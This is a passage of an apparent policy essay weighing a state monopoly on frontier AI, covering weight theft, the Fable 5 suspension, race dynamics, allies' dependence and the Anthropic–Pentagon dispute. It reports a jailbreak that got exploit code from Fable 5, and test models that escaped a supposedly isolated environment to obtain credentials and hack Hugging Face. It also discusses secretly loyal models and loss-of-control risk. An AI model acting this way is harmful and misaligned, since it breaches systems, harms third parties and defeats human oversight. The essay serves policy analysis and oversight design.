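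A government strong enough to take over the industry could also impose strict security rules on several private developers. To justify a monopoly on security grounds, a sole supplier would have to be more secure than private developers under those rules.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organization RAND (2024) drew on interviews with about 30 experts to define five levels of security. Each level adds protections against a stronger attacker.

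| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
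| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network for the weights with no outside connection |

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible with existing technology and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. No company met even level 3 that year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). By mid-2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the leading developers had roughly reached level 3 but were still exposed to foreign states. The same essay describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can cut off the intruders.

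A thief needs only one set of frontier weights, which favours having fewer developers. Suppose a foreign agency has a 10% chance each year of robbing any one of three developers, and that the chances are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

A single supplier with the same defences would reduce this to 10%, if attackers tried no harder. But Forethought expects a single project to attract more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defences are ready. Better protection for every developer would also narrow the gap between one supplier and several. If government help cut the risk to 3% per developer, three developers would face a combined risk of about 9%, about six percentage points more than a single developer.

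Merging three developers would leave one security system that can fail instead of three, but a merged company of the same total size would have just as many employees for a spy to recruit. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought this limit unnecessary or impractical. A private developer could adopt it as easily as a state-owned one.

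A supplier that serves a whole country also cannot keep its working model on a network with no outside connection. RAND found that protecting a model to level 5 while it is in daily use would need more research. One approach is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights takes nearly 12 days to copy, which gives guards time to notice the theft. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would work without slowing the service for ordinary users. The state could isolate its best model and sell a weaker one, but its customers would then lose access to frontier AI.

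Governments can vet staff more thoroughly than companies can, and their intelligence agencies know how foreign spies work, but even these agencies lose secrets. In 2017 hackers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The US and British governments concluded that North Korean hackers then used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

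Training methods are even harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that these methods exist in documents, code and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them. A merged laboratory would let its researchers read all of each other's results, which would help innovation but also give a single spy access to more secrets.

A state could give private firms much of the protection that it could give its own firm. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four approaches for AI. It concluded that standards set by law would give the most security, including against foreign states, but would also cost the industry most. Under these standards, inspectors would visit developers,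 government hackers would test their defences, and a regulator could suspend a developer that failed. These conclusions are judgements, since no government has yet tried such a regime on frontier developers.

The government could also pay for some of the necessary research. IFP, an American think tank, published a proposal for a national programme to develop level 5 security and offer it to government and industry.

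A well-protected sole supplier would probably have its model weights stolen less often than today's developers, but most of the improvement would come from the protection rather than the merger. Forethought thinks a merger would help more against criminals and weaker states than against China, which has the means to attack a well-defended target and would have more reason to do so after a merger.

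### Keeping the service running

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could take a frontier model out of use. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals from both versions, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

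Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched both versions off for everyone. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was running a program that tested Fable 5 about once a minute, and it lost access at 9:59 that evening, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including older and cheaper ones. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, considered the jailbreak much more dangerous than Anthropic did and said the company had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein found the facts murky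 and noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the public got the model back on July 1.

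*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the shutdown interrupted businesses in the middle of their work. Customers who used the models through a cloud company lost access too. But customers could still use other models. The error message that Willison received recommended Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and OpenAI and Google were still selling theirs. The choice was narrower than usual because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

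If a sole supplier had received the same order, the damage would have depended on how many of its models had the flaw. Customers could have used an older model if the supplier still ran one and the government considered it safe. If all the supplier's models had shared the flaw, the only alternatives would have been foreign or open-weight models, which the state might have banned or restricted to protect its monopoly.

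Officials would then have to choose between leaving a dangerous model running and stopping work in hospitals, banks and their own departments. They might well leave it running. If there are several suppliers, a government can withdraw one model with much less disruption, so competition makes it easier to act on a safety warning.

A widely used product with a flaw can also do great damage before anyone withdraws it. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. If every bank and ministry used the same AI model, an attacker who learned how to manipulate it could try the same method on all of them.

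The United States took a similar risk with the space shuttle. In the early 1980s the government planned to launch nearly all its satellites on the shuttle and began to phase out older rockets. The shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, and NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. Two of the older types of rocket also failed that spring, so for a time the country could launch very few large satellites. The government later went back to using several kinds of rocket.

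Having several AI suppliers would not give perfect protection either. Suppose three equal suppliers each fail for 1% of the year, or nearly four days. If their failures were independent, all three would be down together for only about 30 seconds a year. In practice they depend on the same chipmakers and cloud companies, so one fault could stop more than one of them. And if one failed, the other two would each need 50% more compute to take on its customers, which they might not have during a chip shortage.

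Several suppliers are better than one for continuity of supply, and rules could make them more dependable. A regulator could require developers to keep older models running and require important customers to practise switching. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) criticizes the government for having no standard way to assess a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies. Anthropic has proposed rating each jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. Officials could use such a scale with a state supplier too, but the supplier's customers would still have no domestic competitor to switch to.

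### Accidents and the race to release

Competition can push developers to release a model before they have tested it properly. Suppose two developers would each earn $10 billion if both spent three more months on tests. If only one did, it would earn $7 billion and the other $12 billion. If neither did, accidents would put off some customers and each would earn $9 billion. Whatever its competitor does, each developer earns more by skipping the tests, so both skip them and earn $9 billion instead of $10 billion.

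A state that owned both developers could order the tests. A law requiring both private developers to run them would have the same effect, provided inspectors could tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Forethought thinks such regulation is feasible but accepts it would be difficult in such a new field.

Foreign competitors or a minister's deadline could still rush a sole supplier. NASA had no American rival to the shuttle in 1986. The night before Challenger's last flight, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials objected to a delay, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

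Competition can also make AI safer. Forethought mentions that developers have reason to look for faults in each other's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can recognize them. Researchers at Amazon found the Fable 5 jailbreak. Amazon sells its own models, although it also invests in Anthropic and provides some of its compute. If one firm employed nearly everyone with experience of frontier models, few people outside it would know how to check its work. Foreign developers could still test models it sold abroad, but not those it used only at home.

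Some accidents happen during internal testing rather than because a model was released too early. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, with some safeguards turned off, in a computer environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI for turning off safeguards and isolating the test poorly. They point out that rules about public releases do not cover such tests. A state laboratory could make the same mistake, so any safety standard should cover work inside the laboratory, whoever owns it.

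The greatest fear is loss of control, in which developers cannot stop a very capable model from pursuing aims they did not intend. Forethought argues that the ability to slow down would be most valuable when AI is moving from human-level ability to far beyond it. A government with a sole supplier could pause all domestic frontier development with one order. A regulator whose approval was required for every large training run could do the same if it could detect unreported runs. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a central project without enough caution could leave the country less secure than it is now, so the project's internal safety rules would matter a great deal.

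A single supplier would therefore make accidents less likely only if its managers were more careful than those of well-regulated competing firms, and merging the firms would not in itself give them a reason to take more care.

### A longer lead or a faster race

A country that is well ahead in AI has time to work on safety. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of China's and pooling their compute would gain them another six. The United States could then pause for several months and still be ahead. But if China pooled its own resources and gained four months, the American lead would be eight months instead of twelve. If bureaucracy then slowed the United States by three months, the lead would fall to five, less than at the start. If China stole the model weights, the lead would almost disappear.

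Forethought forecasts that centralizing American development would probably intensify the race, because China would speed up and try harder to steal the weights. But China might be unable to respond so strongly, because its companies own far less AI compute than American ones, so it has less to pool. Forethought accepts that a shortage of compute in China could prove its forecast wrong. China could also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips.

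A longer lead improves safety only if leaders are willing to use it to slow down. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches human abilities. A president who had created a national project to beat China would find it politically hard to announce a pause, even with a year's lead.

The Cairo Review raises a concern about how American policy looks from Beijing. In June 2026, reports appeared that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The closer American laboratories are to the government, the more likely Chinese officials are to see them as part of a national security project, and to see American safety rules as a way of keeping China out. State ownership would make it hard for those officials to conclude otherwise.

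Belfield is more hopeful about a project that the United States would share with its allies and private companies. The paper argues that such a project could be more secure and less threatening than competing national or corporate projects, and could eventually lead to agreements with rival countries. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to visit than if several companies ran their own projects.

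But an agreement with China would not require a single supplier. Belfield also describes an international agency that would check how each country regulates its developers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, has suggested something similar that might include China. The effect of a sole American supplier on the race depends mainly on how China would respond, and nobody has good evidence about that.

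### Countries that would have to buy from it

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so most other countries have to buy access from one of them. The June order cut off American allies along with everyone else. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That may be right, but a hospital in Lyon that relied on an American model would need a backup whatever the motive.

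A sole state supplier would make it easier for the US government to refuse foreign customers or coerce them. These customers can now switch between American developers, and private developers want to keep their business. A state-owned firm that cared less about profit would lose less by turning them away, and the government could order it to do so without a licensing rule. The government could also demand concessions in return for access. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of a technology partnership with the United States.

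Surveillance would be another worry. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that a state at the centre of a global network can cut others off or watch what passes through it. A French ministry that used an American state-owned model would be sending its questions to a company owned by a foreign government.

Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems to avoid this kind of dependence, because the United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signals. Woodward and Rogoyski think that most countries could not do the same with frontier AI, because the cost of keeping up rises every year. They recommend running open-weight models on domestic computers for sensitive work, which they estimate would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars.

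In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. A country that relied on Kimi K3 would have weaker tools for finding flaws in its own systems, but no foreign government could switch off its downloaded copy.

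The June order has already made Chinese models more attractive. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers. The American uranium monopoly lost most of its foreign market after it stopped taking orders. An American AI monopoly could also lose foreign customers if they did not trust it.

Security standards for private developers would not protect allies from losing access, since Anthropic was a private company when the government cut off its customers. Allies would be safer with suppliers in more than one country and a treaty that set out when a government could withdraw a model and how much notice it had to give. Holding their own copies of the weights would protect them even better against a cutoff, but each copy would give thieves another place to attack.

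## Who could hold the owner to account?

A government that owned the only supplier of frontier models would control the country's best AI along with its police, army and regulators. No government has had that combination, so the argument against it is partly a forecast. Firmer evidence comes from American constitutional law, older public bodies, and a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

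### How a monopoly could lead to a seizure of power

The argument that a sole state supplier would concentrate power dangerously depends on four claims:

1. The supplier has the most capable AI in the country.
2. Nobody else in the country can match that AI or properly check how the supplier uses it.
3. The supplier's owner also commands the police, the army and the regulators.
4. AI can do much of the work for which governments now need people's cooperation.

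If all of this is true, a few people at the top of the government could use AI to keep power unlawfully, and the rest of the country would find it very hard to stop them.

Competition pushes developers to sell good models quickly and cheaply. Forethought expects a single project to lack that incentive, so the project could keep its best systems for itself while everyone else used weaker ones. Private developers hold models back too, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but a competitor can end their advantage by releasing something similar.

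Outsiders would also find it harder to check the supplier's work. Someone who controls training could make a model secretly loyal to one person or faction, so that it helps them when it matters but behaves normally for almost everyone else. Forethought thinks a single project could hide this more easily, because fewer independent people would have the skill and motive to expose it. Competing developers today test each other's products and hire each other's staff, although they can't look inside each other's models.

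Forethought expects every leading American developer to work closely with the government. The president and a few senior officials could not follow five developers closely, but they could follow one, and that developer would gain access to the government's other resources. State ownership would bring the developer and the government even closer, because the government would normally choose the firm's directors.

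Would-be dictators have often failed because people would not obey them. In March 1920 rebel troops took control of Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, workers went on strike, and the new government collapsed within days. AI that could run a ministry, or weapons that needed no soldiers, would weaken this protection.

This last step is the least certain. AI agents already do a great deal of office work, but making arrests and occupying buildings still takes people. As long as that is true, a coup will be difficult even for a government with a monopoly on AI. A governing party could still abuse the monopoly in less obvious ways, such as giving its own campaign a better model than its opponents had.

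The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to someone else's arbitrary power. On this view, people who could use frontier AI only as long as officials allowed it would be less free, even if the officials never refused anyone.

### Forethought's verdict

Forethought's best guess is that centralizing Western AI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It calls its analysis a rough research note, and it is less sure of this guess than it is that nobody should be confident either way. It also thinks that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

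Whether a single project is worth the added risk of dictatorship depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose, for illustration, that a single project would cut the risk of losing control by a quarter but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 8% should oppose the project, because it would reduce that risk by only two points. Someone who puts it at 40% should favour the project, because the reduction would be ten points. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates, and they doubt that a single project would reduce it much.

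Governments could write checks and balances into a single project's rules. Forethought objects that a government could later drop them, whereas private developers have to compete to survive. A government willing to ignore its own rules might also take over private developers, but that would be harder than quietly weakening a charter, because the government would have to act openly and the developers could go to court.

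### Elected governments and unelected executives

Private developers also concentrate power, and citizens cannot elect or remove the founders who control Anthropic, Google and Meta. A state-owned supplier would answer, at least indirectly, to voters, the legislature and the courts.

A state-owned supplier might also have to disclose more. The US Freedom of Information Act covers corporations that the federal government controls, but not private companies. A journalist could ask a state-owned supplier for the kinds of documents that OpenAI can keep private. However, the Act exempts classified information and trade secrets, and a frontier developer has a lot of both.

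Other public checks are weaker than they look. Voters choose a president for many reasons, and few would change their vote over how a supplier trained its model. Congress can cut an agency's budget, but a profitable state-owned firm wouldn't need money from Congress. Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, can lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

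The executives of a private company cannot arrest anyone, and their customers can leave if the company has competitors. Customers of a private monopoly would lose that second protection, so the case for state ownership is much stronger when the alternative is a single private supplier than when it is several regulated ones.

Supporters of state ownership can also argue that private developers are hardly independent of the state now. The Cairo Review points out that the leading laboratories need the government's help with chips, power, permits, contracts and foreign markets. It argues that the real contest is over who has the authority to release a model, and that ownership matters less. But in the Fable 5 episode, a cloud company, a developer and several government agencies had some influence over the outcome. If the supplier were state-owned and had its own data centres, only the government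 would have that influence.

### Regulating a firm the government owns

A government that owned its only supplier would have to judge whether the firm's models were safe. But as a customer it would want models with few restrictions, and as an owner and tax collector it would want them on sale soon.

Regulators seem to treat public bodies more leniently than private ones. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities, such as power plants and water utilities, under American clean-air and drinking-water laws. The public facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalize them. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments and had a state or federal regulator. A national government that regulated its own AI firm would be even less independent of it.

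Nuclear power is a closer precedent. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and judged their safety. Congress split it in 1974 because many people thought it could not do both jobs properly.

Abdullahi (2026) noted in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that even OpenAI's proposed 5% stake raised questions about regulatory conflicts. The extra money involved would be modest, however. Suppose a safety test delays a model and costs its developer $10 billion in profit. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the government loses $2.1 billion even if it owns no shares. A 5% stake adds 5% of the remaining $7.9 billion, or about $0.4 billion, while full ownership brings the government's total loss to $10 billion.

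A small stake matters mainly because it could lead the government to favour one developer. The government taxes every developer at the same rate, so it has little financial reason to care which of them wins a customer, but it would have one if it owned shares in only one of them. A fund holding 5% of every leading developer, as OpenAI has proposed, would avoid favouritism between those companies, but it would still lose money whenever a newcomer took their customers. If the fund paid dividends to the public, voters might also resent a regulator whose decisions reduced those payments.

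Private ownership doesn't guarantee independent regulation, because regulators can become too friendly with the industry they oversee. R Street cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the agency that set airline routes and fares. Kahn found it so captured that abolishing it seemed the only effective remedy.

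### Who decides what the model may say

Whoever directs post-training can influence what millions of people read about politics, history and the government. The influence could be slight. For example, a model might mention a minister's achievements first and scandals last. Researchers could test for this by asking the model matched questions about the government and the opposition. But without other frontier models for comparison, they would find it harder to show that an answer was slanted rather than merely cautious.

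Governments can pressure companies over speech without owning them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. According to R Street, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and a comedian's remarks about Trump. R Street expects officials with stakes in AI companies to try similar tactics. It quotes the free-speech advocate Greg Lukianoff, who fears that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

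Britain's experience with broadcasting was milder. The BBC, a public corporation, had a legal monopoly on British television until 1955. From 1944 it agreed not to broadcast discussions of any issue that Parliament would debate within the next two weeks. In 1955 the government made this rule compulsory for both the BBC and the new commercial channel, and did not suspend it until December 1956. The BBC was more independent of ministers than most state-owned firms, yet for over a decade it kept the most urgent political questions off the air. People could still read about them in privately owned newspapers.

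American law would give users of a state-owned model some protection. The artist Michael Lebron leased a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a work that attacked the politics of the Coors brewing family. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, refused to display it. In Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation (1995), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the First Amendment applied to Amtrak, even though Congress had declared by law that Amtrak was not a government agency.

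Under this ruling, a corporation counts as part of the government for constitutional rights if the government

- created it by a special law,
- did so to pursue governmental objectives, and
- keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

A private company can generally close a user's account because the user criticized the president, but a sole supplier that Congress set up in this way could not.

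But the Lebron rule might not cover a failing developer that the government rescued and planned to sell later, because the government's control might not count as permanent. In 2017 a federal appeals court held for this reason that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not part of the government, although a federal agency had been running it since 2008. Senator Sanders's bill would give the government half the votes in AI companies, so those companies might not meet the test either.

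The First Amendment also does little to stop the government from expressing its own opinions. If a court regarded a model's answers as government speech, officials could probably make the model defend their policies. If it regarded the model as a place where users express themselves, officials would have much less freedom to favour one side. The Supreme Court has not decided which description fits a chatbot. A plaintiff who wins the right to sue can also still lose the case, as Lebron did. His case went back to a lower court, which ruled that Amtrak could keep all political advertising off that billboard.

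### Anthropic against the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it could not see what the military asked Claude and could not change a model or switch it off once the military had it.

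In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's abilities in mind. American agencies have bought phone-location data from commercial brokers, for example, and AI could combine such records into a detailed account of someone's life. The Pentagon denied wanting to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement, but it objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful operations.

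On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act or blacklist the company as a security risk if it did not. Two days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the terms, though he pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks.

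On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's compute. Hegseth also wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces.

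In the August ruling against the blacklisting, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that officials had no evidence that the company would sabotage its model. The Pentagon had even kept negotiating after the blacklisting, and one official told Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she did not accept that it could try to ruin Anthropic.

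A month later the government won a parallel case under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. It treated the blacklisting as a response to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech, as the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. The dissenting judge did not think the law treats a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

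On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

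Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $50 million every six months, roughly 0.3% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on dealing with military contractors was far more dangerous, and without the courts it might have forced the company to give in.

But the Pentagon could still get AI from other companies after Anthropic refused. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". When several developers compete, one company's refusal can start a public argument but can't set national policy.

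### What a state-owned supplier could not refuse

| Supplier | If its managers refuse a lawful use | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Several private companies | The government buys from another company | The public may hear of the dispute, but the use can go ahead |
| One private company | The government has no other domestic source | The company has a veto until the government compels it or takes it over |
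| One state-owned firm | The government replaces the managers | The use goes ahead unless a law or the staff prevent it |

Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives would be strongest against a single private supplier, because its founders could decide which weapons the country could build. State ownership would remove that veto, but also several kinds of refusal that Anthropic was able to make.

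A private company can turn down a contract, insist on limits stricter than the law, or refuse to retrain its model for a new purpose. It can withhold the next version if a customer breaks the agreement, which matters because Anthropic had no control over the copies the military already held. It can also end the relationship, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The managers of a state-owned firm could advise against a use, but the state could overrule or dismiss them.

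A private company can also sue the government and criticize it in public. A state-owned firm's charter might allow it to sue, but ministers could appoint directors who would drop the case. Its managers would probably have less freedom to speak. American courts let the government restrict its employees' speech more than other people's, and since Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006) the First Amendment has not protected what public employees say as part of their official duties. A chief executive who warned on the firm's behalf that its model was unsafe to use in weapons could lose the job and have no free-speech claim.

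A state-owned supplier could still refuse an illegal order, but Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about uses that the Pentagon considered lawful. Many people would say that Congress, not a company, should decide which of those uses to forbid. Congress could ban mass surveillance with AI, and the ban would bind the government whoever owned the supplier. Until Congress did so, a state-owned supplier would have no solid basis for refusing to help with it, even if advances in AI quickly made the old surveillance laws inadequate.

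Officials sometimes refuse anyway. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that a secret surveillance programme was legal. He and the director of the FBI prepared to resign, and President Bush agreed to change the programme. The public heard nothing about it until late 2005, whereas Anthropic's dispute was in the newspapers before the Pentagon's deadline. The threat to resign worked because the president needed those officials. A government that used AI for more of its work would need fewer people who could refuse.

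## Which designs could keep the benefits and limit the harms?

A law could limit what a sole state supplier does, let outsiders stop its riskiest projects, or divide its ownership among several countries. A government could also keep several suppliers and pursue the benefits of public ownership another way. No government has tried any of these designs on a frontier developer. The evidence comes from economic models, from a company that adapts other developers' models, and from older public bodies, including one that ran a worldwide satellite network.

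### A supplier that only does pre-training

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggests having one body pre-train frontier models and do very little else. This Pre-Training Project would also test the models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products, check that the products were safe for their particular uses, and sell access. The project could do some post-training for its own work, such as making AI agents to help its researchers, but it could not sell anything to the public.

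The design is mainly meant to limit the concentration of power. A project with no products of its own would have no competitive reason to give its customers worse service. Because the companies would do their own post-training, users could also choose between models that handle politics and other contested subjects differently. Since nobody else in the West could increase the compute used in pre-training, domestic developers would not race each other to train larger models.

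Davidson expects the project to be unable to charge monopoly prices, but this would take a further rule. Recall the pricing example in which a unit costs $1 to run, training costs $10 billion a year and customers buy 10 − P billion units. Suppose the companies compete so hard that they charge only the running cost plus the project's fee, f. The project then collects

f × (9 − f)

billion dollars, which is highest when f is $4.50. Users pay $5.50, the same as they would pay an ordinary monopolist. A fee of $1.30 would cover the cost of training and bring the price down to $2.30, but a regulator would have to set it.

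The project would also have to decide where to keep the weights. If it gave copies to six companies, the weights could be stolen from seven places. If each had an independent 10% chance of theft a year, the chance of at least one theft a year would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. If the companies instead adapted the model on the project's computers, the weights would be safer, but the project could monitor their business and cut off their access.

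### Where pre-training ends

The Pre-Training Project would control the frontier only if pre-training determined most of what a model can do, and it now determines less than it did. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major recent gains to reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of model ability grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, though the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused it.

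This matters for safety as well as for control. Reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks that it previously could not do, however long it worked on them, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*. The project could therefore test a base model, find it harmless and pass it to a company whose further training made it dangerous.

Companies that adapt a base model can add a lot of training of their own. The coding company Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it used more compute to post-train that model than had gone into pre-training its base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an older open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Cursor's own training took 85% of the total compute, according to *Model Drop* (2026), which would be nearly six times as much as the base model took. When Cursor adapted the same base for an earlier version, it began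 with further pre-training on code. Lawmakers who reserved pre-training to the state would have to decide whether to allow this.

Composer shows that a company can do valuable work on a base model it did not make, which supports part of Davidson's idea. But Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which Davidson's design would make illegal. The most ambitious adapters would probably be the first to resent this ban.

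The project also saves less money as post-training takes a larger share of compute. Suppose six companies share one base model and do the rest separately. If pre-training takes 85% of the compute needed for a finished model, they use 71% less compute than if each did everything. If it takes 15%, they use 12.5% less. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* implies that the project would also need far more compute for experiments than for the final runs, so it would not be cheap to run.

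A law could limit the compute that companies add after pre-training. But Cursor added more than 50 times what a limit of 10% of the base model's compute would have allowed, and a generous limit would let companies do dangerous training outside the project. It would be better to test each finished model again, whoever trained it. The government would then need to regulate the companies as well as run the project.

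### Separating the laboratory from the data centres

Schneier and Sanders would divide the business differently, between a public laboratory and the utilities that run its data centres. They mainly want AI to serve the public instead of shareholders. The laboratory would take no advertising money and train only on properly licensed data. They cite public supercomputing centres in the United States, Germany and Australia as precedents for the utilities.

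If the laboratory published its weights, the utilities could compete, because a customer in Ohio could send requests to a data centre in Oregon. Water customers, by contrast, depend on a local supplier. But publication would give the model to every foreign government and criminal who wanted it. If the laboratory kept the weights secret, it would have to choose which utilities could run the model, so it would again control access. The laboratory would also still make products that competed with those of other firms, a conflict the Pre-Training Project avoids.

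The utilities' finances are probably the weakest part of the plan. Water pipes last for decades, while AI chips can become outdated within a few years. Suppose a utility buys $10 billion of chips and plans to recover the cost over five years. If better chips make them uncompetitive after three, it still has $4 billion to recover. A water company could add this to its bills because its customers can't leave, but AI customers could switch to another region's data centre, and local taxpayers would have to pay.

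### Rules inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse tries to make a single supplier more careful without breaking it up. The paper describes safety rules for a US government project to build AI that matches people in every kind of mental work, but takes no position on whether such a project should exist.

Congress would set up a civilian board of technical experts with the power to stop the project. The engineers would need its approval before pre-training a model, post-training it, using it inside the project, or giving it access to more computer systems. Each time, they would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough. The board could approve the step only by a supermajority, so if it had five members and required two-thirds, any two members could block it.

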